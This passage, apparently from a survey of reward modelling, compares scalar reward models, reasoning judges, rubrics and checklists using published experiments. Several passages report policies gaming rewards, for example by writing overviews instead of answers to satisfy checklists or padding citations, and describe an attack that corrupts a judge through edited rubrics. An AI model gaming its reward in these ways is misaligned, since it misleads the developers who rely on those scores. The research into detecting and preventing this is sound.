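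Human checking contributed most of the improvement in quality. In a test of one round, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with people raised it by 2.3. The gain from human checking depended on how much help the annotators had. In another test, the score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had written guidelines for each pair, and by 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well.

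These tools help most when there are facts to check, and the benchmarks mostly test correctness. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of the dataset, and creative writing makes up 4.1%. The annotators prioritized objective pairs and discarded pairs they couldn't decide on. The project provides strong evidence that scalar models benefit from cleaner labels, but little evidence about how many pairs a reward model needs to judge stories.

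### More votes, but no better at predicting taste

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of scale on subjective preferences more directly in *WorldPM*. They trained scalar reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of mostly technical question-and-answer forums, using net votes as labels. They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on other datasets during training.

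The loss fell steadily for all three models on tests with planted errors or off-topic answers. On mathematics, code and factual questions, it fell consistently only for the largest model. On subjective preferences, it soon stopped falling for all three and sometimes rose. The subjective labels came from Chatbot Arena users, HelpSteer2's trained annotators and GPT-4.

The researchers suspect a conflict over style. In the forum pairs, the longer answer won more often. Early in training, the 72-billion-parameter model was right on 82% of the pairs where the longer answer won, but only 57% of those where the shorter one did. More data gradually raised accuracy on the second group without lowering it on the first, so the model relied less on length. That improvement would lower its measured accuracy on labels that favour long answers.

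Style can't be the whole explanation, though. On HelpSteer2, correcting for length and formatting made little difference, yet the loss still didn't fall with more data. The researchers leave the question open. The match between training and test data may also matter, since votes on programming answers contain little information about what makes a story moving. In LitBench, scalar models learned story preferences well enough from votes on stories. The WorldPM result shows that more labels of one kind may not improve predictions of another kind of preference, but not that subjective preferences are impossible to learn.

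The forum votes were still useful as preparation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter reward models on three preference datasets, starting either from an ordinary language model or from WorldPM. These are the percentages of Chatbot Arena votes that the models predicted correctly, after correcting for style:

| Fine-tuning data | Without forum votes | With forum votes |
|---|---|---|
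| HelpSteer2, about 7,000 pairs | 64.8 | 66.7 |
| UltraFeedback, about 100,000 pairs | 65.1 | 66.9 |
| RLHFlow, about 800,000 pairs | 68.1 | 68.9 |

Training on 7,000 pairs plus the forum votes worked better than training on 100,000 pairs without the votes. The datasets differ in more than size, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of size. But it suggests that a developer can replace many purpose-made comparisons with votes that people cast for other reasons.

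### Why labels go out of date

A preference dataset covers answers that particular models wrote at a particular time. As training changes the policy's answers, the reward model has to score them using patterns it learned from the old ones, and the dataset has no labels to correct it where those patterns no longer hold. The resulting errors can lead to over-optimisation. To fix the scores, the developer has to collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain the reward model.

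Adding more pairs from the old policy is an inefficient remedy. Suppose the number of sources cited per report in a dataset is normally distributed, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If citing more sources raises the score, the policy may soon cite 13. That is four standard deviations above the mean, a level that only about one report in 32,000 reaches. A dataset of 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 reports, would contain about four such reports, too few for the reward model to learn whether the extra sources are useful or padding. Making the dataset ten times larger would add only about 34 more. A few hundred comparisons of the new policy's reports would cover this range far better.

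Stiennon and colleagues collected their data in large batches and retrained the reward model on everything gathered so far. They also found that an automatic measure of quality can become less accurate as the policy changes. ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only to imitate people. On summaries from policies trained with human feedback, ROUGE agreed with labelers about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the reward models agreed with them 62% of the time.

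Meta repeatedly collected new preference labels while developing Llama 2. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train their models, the team started its reward models on public datasets while it gathered its own comparisons. *Llama 2* reports 14 weekly batches of these comparisons, with answers from newer, better versions of the chatbot. Over time, annotators rated many more pairs as nearly equal and far fewer as clearly different.

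Near-ties make each refresh more expensive because their labels are less reliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of cases where they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, so this difference could be due to chance. If the figures are accurate, and each label independently matches a person's settled preference at a fixed rate, the majority of three labels on a clear pair is about as reliable as the majority of 11 on a close one.

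Skywork-Reward-V2 is a more recent example of repeated labeling, but its eight rounds targeted the reward model's mistakes rather than tracking a policy's progress. All the answers came from existing public datasets, so the rounds could fill gaps in that collection but couldn't cover new kinds of answers that a policy might produce later.

Comparing answers from a stronger model in advance may not remove the need to refresh the labels, because the policy doesn't necessarily come to write like the stronger model. Training moves the policy towards whatever raises its score, which may be padding or false precision that the stronger model rarely produces. If the pairs match the stronger model's answers with weaker ones, the reward model can also learn to recognise the stronger model's vocabulary or formatting instead of its better reasoning.

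In *Chasing the Tail*, scalar reward models trained on pairs of strong models' answers produced a worse policy than those trained on pairs from the starting policy. Training on both kinds of pairs worked best, but used about twice as much data. This is some evidence that answers from stronger models help as a supplement to the policy's own answers, but not as a replacement.

### Labels from other models

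Language models can label pairs in place of people. GPT-4 supplied the judgements in UltraFeedback, one of the datasets in the WorldPM experiment, and the survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes another collection with about a million AI-generated preferences. In a sample budget, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a careful human label and $0.05 for one from a language model that has seen human examples. At those prices, $50,000 buys both 50,000 human labels and 500,000 machine labels.

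They also tested how often different methods reproduced their human-verified labels:

| Who made the new labels | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labeled examples | 93% | 84% |

Language models alone came much closer to people on objective pairs than on subjective ones. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the combined methods, because the people who made the original labels had also used language models and model-written guidelines. The researchers couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models on millions of pairs, so current models might do better.

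Cheap labels can pass the judge's stylistic preferences on to a reward model. In the WorldPM tests, correcting for length and formatting changed the results considerably on GPT-4's labels and crowd votes, but hardly at all on labels from HelpSteer2's trained annotators. A reward model trained on GPT-4's choices could therefore learn its formatting preferences along with its judgement of quality. Crowd votes carry a similar risk, so how carefully labels are made matters as well as whether a person made them.

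### Ratings in place of pairs

*Self-Improvement of Open-Ended and Long-Form Responses via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, by Liang, Li and colleagues, describes PrefBERT, a scalar reward model trained without preference pairs. PrefBERT has only 150 million parameters. It reads a reference answer and a new answer, and predicts a rating s from 1 to 5, rescaled as (s − 1)/4. It was trained on about 19,000 rated examples, while the pairwise model used for comparison was trained on 80,000 pairs.

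In one example, the prompt asked for a 66-word appeal to save a cancelled television series. One answer misunderstood the request and ran to 688 words, and a human rater gave it 1 out of 5. Another met the request in 58 words and was rated 4. The pairwise model scored the long answer higher, at 0.37 against 0.22, while PrefBERT scored the short one higher, at 0.82 against 0.45.

The researchers then used each reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. GPT-4 judged the two resulting policies better than a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model without this training. PrefBERT matched a larger reward model with fewer examples, but its task was easier because its input included a reference answer. Each of the about 29,500 prompts in the policy's training set needed one. PrefBERT's input doesn't include the prompt, so it may give too low a score to a good story that takes a different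 approach from the reference.

A dataset can also combine ratings and pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* calls rating individual answers costly, and proposes adding "good", "normal" or "bad" labels to only some of the pairs. Across four sizes of reward model, this raised average accuracy by at most one point on three benchmarks.

### Whether pairs are the expensive part

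Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) point out in *C2* that preference pairs are widely available and reusable, while rubrics are expensive to obtain from people or commercial models. Their method trains a judge to use rubrics, starting from only 5,000 preference pairs.

For each pair of answers, a language model writes 16 checklists of yes-or-no questions. The researchers measure how much each checklist changes the model's confidence in the answer labelled as better. They keep the most helpful checklist and the most misleading one, and discard the pair if either kind is missing. One copy of the model learns to write helpful checklists. Another learns to choose the better answer and to recognise misleading checklists, which it then ignores.

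That safeguard matters because a bad checklist can be worse than none. On 300 difficult pairs, a judge built on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a checklist, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a bad one. GPT-5 had rated the checklists good or bad partly by how well they separated the chosen answer from the rejected one.

C2 raised the Qwen judge's average accuracy across four benchmarks from 74.7% to 78.5%, about the same as using checklists from a model four times larger. With an older model, Tulu 3, it raised accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3%, far below the 70.4% reached with the larger model's checklists. Both baselines were reasoning judges trained on the same pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that a scalar model would need more data.

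It does show that a small set of existing preference pairs can replace a costly collection of rubrics. But those pairs were cheap because they came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 made the choices. At $8 a pair, 5,000 expert comparisons of research reports would cost about $40,000.

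## Judges that write out their reasons and criteria

A judge that writes out its reasons and criteria before deciding could, in principle, address all three complaints. People could read its criteria, it could assess accuracy and style separately, and it might need fewer preference pairs because its language model has already learned a good deal about writing. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han et al., 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, argues that explicit criteria overcome the coarseness of scalar rewards, their limited expressiveness and their vulnerability to gaming. But a later chapter collects evidence that rubrics can fail in much the same ways.

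### Reasoning before the verdict

*RM-R1* (2025) describes generative reward models that write out their reasoning. Given a prompt and two answers, they identify the type of task, write criteria for it, assess both answers against those criteria and pick the better one. The researchers first trained the models to imitate good written reasoning, then used reinforcement learning to make their verdicts match the labels on preference pairs. Like other judges rewarded only for their verdicts, these models can reach the correct verdict through faulty reasoning.

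All this writing takes time. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, measured about 900 to 1,100 tokens per judgement for a 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Their own judge reasons in writing only when it is unsure. It starts with a verdict, A or B, and the probabilities it gave the two options determine its confidence:

c = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

If c is at least 5, meaning the model assigns one verdict at least 148 times the probability of the other, the first verdict stands. Otherwise the model reconsiders in writing and gives a final verdict. To train it to revise its first verdict, the researchers forced that verdict to be A in one copy of each training example and B in another, and rewarded only the final verdict. A version trained without this step averaged 82.7% when it always reconsidered, compared with 82.9% for the version trained with the step, although the researchers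 call the step crucial.

Wu and colleagues built their Fast-Slow judge on the same idea. It also checks how much probability has leaked to words other than A and B, and it reasons in writing only if both measures signal doubt. Here is how accurate the two judges are with and without reasoning, next to a scalar model built on the same network as the Fast-Slow judge:

| Judge | Reasons in writing | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
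|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B, scalar | Never | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 83.2 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B | Never | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B | When unsure | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Fast-Slow, 8B | Always | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| CAMEL, 14B | Never | 90.5 | 74.8 | 65.2 | 76.8 |
| CAMEL, 14B | When unsure | 92.4 | 81.9 | 69.1 | 81.1 |
| CAMEL, 14B | Always | 92.8 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 82.9 |

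Reasoning clearly helps these judges. It raises the Fast-Slow judge's average score by nearly seven points. That judge learned from only 20,000 preference pairs, but with reasoning it scores about as well as a scalar model that learned from 26 million. Written reasoning can therefore reduce the amount of preference data a judge needs, though probably by less than the gap between 20,000 and 26 million pairs, because the Skywork team had already got strong results from 290,000 of its curated pairs.

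The evidence that these judges are more accurate is weaker. The Fast-Slow judge beats the scalar model only on RM-Bench. Another Skywork-Reward-V2 model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scores 92.8% there, higher than any judge in the table. Zhu and colleagues say that CAMEL beats the best earlier model by 3.2 points, but they left Skywork-Reward-V2 out of the comparison. The three benchmarks mainly cover chat, safety, mathematics and code. On stories, LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench gave conflicting results.

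On one GPU, the 8-billion-parameter Fast-Slow judge takes 0.12 seconds to give an immediate verdict and 27 seconds to give a reasoned one. Reasoning only in uncertain cases cuts the average from 26 seconds to 19, still about 160 times as long as never reasoning. In reinforcement learning, comparing every pair in a group of eight reports takes 28 judgements, or almost 13 minutes if the judge reasons through them one after another. Running them in parallel is faster but doesn't reduce the total computation.

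### Scoring an answer with a rubric

With a rubric, a judge can score each answer by itself and skip the comparisons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

r(x, y) = Σ w_j · c_j(x, y) / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the weight of that criterion.

One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the problem too fast is risky. Suppose one answer does the calculation properly and recommends all 780. Another recommends 150, explains why and warns of the risk, but shows no calculation. The paper lists a numerical weight for each criterion, and a different set of weights that the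 researchers used in training:

| Criterion | Listed weight | Training weight | Answer recommending 780 | Answer recommending 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 | 5 | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains the partial correction | 4 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the steps | 3 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's data | 3 | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the blood values call for caution | 2 | 0.3 | No | No |
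| Warns about correcting too fast | −1 if missing | 0.9 if present | No | Yes |

With the listed weights, the first answer, which recommends five times the right dose, scores (5 + 3 + 3 − 1)/21, or 0.48, and beats the second, which scores 9/21, or 0.43. With the training weights, the safe answer wins narrowly, 0.49 to 0.45. A weighted sum lets an answer make up for dangerous advice by showing its working, and small changes to the weights decide whether that is enough to win.

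Good weights for rubric criteria are hard to choose. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the importance labels from their rubrics, the trained policy's score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. In their best method, the judge reads the rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up weighted scores for each criterion.

They used this method to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with about 48,000 physician-written criteria, the model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on scores from a judge without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%. This smaller gain is more independent evidence, because GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers.

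Some of the benefit came from information in the reference answers, which the model that wrote the rubrics could see. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench, the researchers varied the rubric and the reference answer separately:

| Judge's method | No reference answer | With reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Mark from 1 to 10, guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

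The paper concludes that even its weakest rubric method significantly beat marking with a reference answer, but the gap is 0.3 points.

None of these baselines is a scalar reward model. The medical experiment in *Chasing the Tail* did include scalar reward models, and the best one beat the first-draft rubric.

### Checklists against scalar reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two directly. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 listed the ways an answer could fail. Qwen then turned these into yes-or-no questions, each with a weight from 0 to 100.

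The same large model then scored two answers from the policy on every question, 25 times each, and short programs checked requirements such as the number of commas. The weighted average decided which answer was better, and the policy trained directly on the resulting pairs. For the baselines, a scalar reward model or the same judge without a checklist chose the better answer:

| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
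|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork, 27B, scalar | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8B, scalar | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklists were the only method that improved the policy on all five benchmarks. On one of them, IFEval, both scalar models lowered its score by about a point. But the paper's title overstates the advantage of checklists, which did best only on InFoBench, FollowBench and IFEval, the benchmarks that test whether an answer meets stated requirements. The Skywork model did better on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which use more general requests, and its lead on AlpacaEval remained after a correction for length (41.5 to 37.1). Requests for stories and advice are probably more like those in Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

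Comparing the same judge with and without a checklist better isolates the effect of the criteria. Adding the checklist raised the InFoBench score by eight points and the FollowBench score by five.

In early runs, the policy sometimes gamed the checklists by writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so the researchers added one question to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight. It asks whether the answer addresses the request directly, leaves out unnecessary information and suits the context. Answering it requires something close to the overall judgement that the specific questions were supposed to replace.

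Grading the answers took about four days on eight high-end GPUs, while training each policy took about three hours. Reducing the scores per question from 25 to five more than halved the grading time, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Criteria written for each comparison

A checklist written in advance can miss the difference that matters between two particular answers. In *Open Rubric System*, the judge writes its criteria after reading both. It follows a general guideline, called a meta-rubric, on how to choose and weigh criteria and which failures are unacceptable. It lists the differences between the two answers, writes weighted criteria that bear on those differences, and gives a verdict v from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better) on each. A program then averages the verdicts:

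s = Σ w_k · v_k / Σ w_k

Suppose a story has a slightly better voice than the reference story (weight 5, verdict 1), a much weaker plot (weight 3, verdict −2) and equal pacing (weight 2, verdict 0). Its score is (5 − 6 + 0)/10, or −0.1, so it narrowly loses. The program can also add or deduct points for requirements it can check exactly, such as a word limit. During training, the reference is a randomly chosen answer from the same group, so a group of eight needs seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair.

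The researchers tune the guideline on about 2,000 human-labeled pairs, without training the judge itself. A language model proposes changes to the text, and they keep the versions that make the judge's verdicts match the labels most often. Tuning raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%. Because the labels change a text rather than a network's weights, people can read what the system learned from them.

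With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 as the judge, the system averaged 82.6% on four benchmarks, compared with 77.6% for the Skywork-Reward-V2 scalar model built on the same network. The rubric judge's lead came from RM-Bench (92.4% to 82.6%) and JudgeBench (89.5% to 73.4%), which mostly test correctness. The scalar model did better on RewardBench 2 (78.2% to 75.1%) and on a set of people's preferences between Chinese chatbot answers (76.4% to 73.5%), the closest of the four to open-ended work. A judge with 235 billion parameters beat the scalar model on all four.

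The researchers then used this larger judge to train an in-house policy, and compared it with the same policy trained on a scalar reward model's scores:

| Reward | JudgeMark-v2 | IFScale | IFEval | Chinese SimpleQA | EQ-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 43.8 | 54.8 | 82.3 | 78.9 | 82.2 | 68.4 |
| Rubric, each answer scored alone | 49.4 | 56.2 | 82.7 | 77.2 | 81.6 | 69.4 |
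| Rubric, answers compared | 54.4 | 59.0 | 83.0 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 71.3 |

Comparing answers accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over the scalar model. Most of the improvement comes from one test, JudgeMark-v2, which measures how well a model grades writing. Without it, the average gain is one point instead of 2.9. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by a point. None of the five tests directly measures the quality of the policy's own reports or short stories.

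The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of the time in each training step, more than writing the answers did.

### Rubrics that make judges worse

A rubric helps only if its criteria are good. *RubricBench* (2026) tests this on 1,147 pairs of answers in which surface features, such as length and formatting, favour the worse answer. Experts wrote a yes-or-no rubric for each pair from the instruction alone, so they couldn't tailor it to the answers. According to Chen and colleagues, replacing model-written rubrics with the experts' rubrics improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics focused on features such as format and length, and missed unstated requirements, such as whether the task was feasible. More computing time didn't fix this. The gap between the two kinds of rubric is probably smaller on ordinary pairs, since the benchmark deliberately uses misleading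 ones.

Bad rubrics can make a judge less accurate than it would be with no rubric. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which naively generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench from 55.6% to 42.9%. The misleading checklists in *C2* had a similar effect.

Human-written rubrics tend to work better in training too. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares them with rubrics written by o3-mini, an OpenAI model, for the same prompts. The human-written rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures, and one win rate rose from 52.8% to 62.2%. But when Gunjal and colleagues trained a policy on physicians' rubrics, it scored 34.8% on HealthBench, slightly below the 35.9% with model-written rubrics based on reference answers. The reference answers apparently supplied expertise that the model lacked, but a request for a short story has no reference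 answer that could do the same.

A good rubric still needs a judge that applies it correctly. Chen and colleagues report that judges favour answers from their own model family, even on fully objective criteria, and mark failed ones as satisfactory up to 50% of the time.

### Near-ties and direct comparisons

Rubrics often fail to separate two acceptable answers. In one example from the checklist experiments, the policy wrote two sensible sentences about a forest when asked for a sentence containing the word "dense". The checklist scored them 97.3 and 96.6, while Skywork, a scalar reward model, scored them 33.1 and 8.0. The researchers consider the scalar model oversensitive to wording, which is a fair criticism for such a simple request. In a poem, though, wording may account for most of the difference between a good answer and an excellent one.

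*Rubricon* (2026) gives an idea of how common near-ties are. It used six methods to write rubrics for the RubricBench pairs and scored each pair three times, for 3,441 comparisons per method. It kept only comparisons in which the two scores differed by more than 0.10. This excluded 38% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the method, even though one answer in every pair is supposed to be better.

The method with the shortest rubrics, about seven criteria each, had the fewest near-ties. This may be partly because each criterion affects the score more in a shorter rubric. If all criteria count equally and scores run from 0 to 1, one criterion changes the score by about 0.14 in a rubric of seven and by 0.05 in a rubric of 20.

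People have similar trouble with rubrics. Yang and colleagues used their lawyers' judgements to rank the three versions of each legal answer, then compared each ranking with the intended order. On their scale, a perfect match is 1, and swapping two neighbouring versions lowers the value to 0.5. The rankings averaged 0.908 when they came from comparisons and 0.150 when they came from rubric scores.

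The gap between individual judgements was much smaller. Each ranking draws on about 50 judgements, and pooling them cancels many errors. The lawyers were right in roughly two-thirds of single comparisons. If errors are independent, the majority of 17 such comparisons is right about 93% of the time. The 0.908 is therefore evidence for pooled comparisons, not for trusting one lawyer's choice between two documents. A preference for longer answers may also have helped the lawyers.

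Comparisons also seem to help in training for creative writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the trained model's win rate against the original did not consistently improve.

In their own method, a frozen copy of the original model compares the stories in each group on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of the other stories it beats. The researchers add a new criterion every 100 steps and give it half the total weight, so that the policy has less time to exploit any one criterion. This policy kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. In comparisons with the original model's stories, GPT-5.2 preferred the new policy's stories 73.9% of the time, and human readers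 preferred them 70.5% of the time. GPT-5.2 preferred the stories of the policy trained on a fixed rubric to the original model's stories only 57.5% of the time. But on another writing benchmark, the two methods were nearly equal, at 80.9 and 80.3.

If the judge always picks a winner, the average win rate within a group is one half, so this reward can't reach a ceiling as a rubric score can. But the judge will rank eight stories even if they are equally good, and then the policy trains on noise, as it can when GRPO magnifies tiny differences in score.

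Separate criteria prevent a judge from overlooking a quality, and comparisons help it distinguish between strong answers. However, all these methods still give the whole answer one reward, which doesn't distinguish its stronger passages from its weaker ones. Fixing that requires a further step, such as matching criteria to passages, as CoCA does.

### What the theorem about fixed criteria proves

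*CARMO* (2024) argues that policies can exploit any fixed rubric, especially when new kinds of prompts make some of its criteria misleading. It therefore uses a language model to write new criteria for each prompt. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the paper also proves that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, some true reward function is uncorrelated with the rubric's score.

A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose a rubric for stories asks whether the tone is light and whether the subject is light, but the reader cares only about whether the tone suits the subject:

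| Light tone | Light subject | Good story |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

If the four kinds of story are equally common, half of the stories with a light tone are good, and so are half of the others. Splitting the stories by subject gives the same result. Neither criterion is correlated with quality, so no weighted sum of the two is correlated with it either.

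Adding a question about whether the tone suits the subject would solve this case, but the longer rubric could still fail to capture another reader's taste. This is always possible when there are more than k + 1 answers for k criteria. Weighted sums of the criteria, plus a constant, span at most k + 1 dimensions, while the space of possible reward functions has one dimension per answer. Some reward function must therefore be uncorrelated with every criterion.

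Chen and colleagues cite the theorem in one chapter as "mathematical confirmation" that scalar rewards must fail, and in the next as a fundamental limit on rubrics. It can't support the preference for rubrics over scalar models, because it concerns fixed criteria and not the number of outputs. By the same reasoning, for every fixed scoring procedure, including one that writes new criteria for each prompt by a fixed method, some reward function is uncorrelated with the scores. The theorem doesn't show that this reward function resembles anything people want.

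The case for adaptive criteria therefore has to come from experiments, and several support it. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a single generic list of criteria for all prompts did worse than lists written for each prompt. In *Open Rubric System*, a judge that wrote its criteria from the prompt alone scored 86.2% on RewardBench 2, while one that read both answers first scored 90.7%.

### Criteria that people can read and edit

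Written criteria make a reward less opaque. A developer who notices that a rubric rewards jargon can delete the criterion responsible, whereas correcting a scalar model usually means collecting new data and retraining it. In *Open Rubric System*, the developer can also inspect the verdict on each criterion and recalculate the total.

Other methods are harder to audit. In the best version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, the judge combines the criteria itself, so nobody can tell how much each one counted. *RM-R1* concludes that its model faithfully follows its own criteria, but bases this on a qualitative analysis of the model's output, which is weaker evidence than changing a feature of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes.

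The judge's interpretation of each criterion also remains hidden. A judge asked whether a report supports its claims might just count the citations, and the policy would learn to add more. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that explicit criteria make rewards easier to audit, but that policies can exploit gaps in the rubric and the judge's errors.

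Even a careful reader may not be able to predict how a rubric's wording will affect a judge. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which small, natural-looking edits to a rubric lowered a judge's accuracy in a chosen subject area by up to 27.9%, while its benchmark results stayed the same. Rubrics therefore make the criteria less opaque, but much of the remaining opacity moves into the judge.

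### Where the need for data goes

Many of these methods still depend on preference pairs. *OpenRubrics* (2025) trains one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. It creates the training rubrics by contrasting the preferred and rejected answers in existing pairs, then discards rubrics that don't lead to the labelled verdict, so errors and biases in the original labels can pass into the rubrics.

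Other methods replace preference pairs with different kinds of expertise. Gunjal and colleagues needed reference answers for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, and HealthBench's 48,000 criteria came from physicians. *Open Rubric System* needed only about 2,000 labelled pairs, and Motwani and colleagues used no new human labels. But in both cases the judge was a finished chatbot, and developers usually train chatbots on preference data.

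These methods can greatly reduce the number of new preference pairs a developer has to collect for each task. They depend instead on people to write criteria and reference answers, and on the judge's own training.

### What companies report using

Researchers at several companies have worked on these methods. *Rubrics as Rewards* comes from Scale AI, the checklist experiments partly from Apple, CAMEL partly from TikTok, and *Open Rubric System* from the application team for Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models. These papers are evidence of what companies are testing, which may differ from what they use to train their released chatbots.

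The Alibaba team comes closest to describing company practice. It trained a 235-billion-parameter in-house policy with its rubric system and reports gains in both internal and public evaluations. It runs open-weight judges on its own machines because commercial ones would cost too much and limit the number of requests. But it lists broader testing in production as future work and still describes scalar reward models as the usual choice. OpenAI did not specify which kind of reward model it used in its account of the GPT-4o update.
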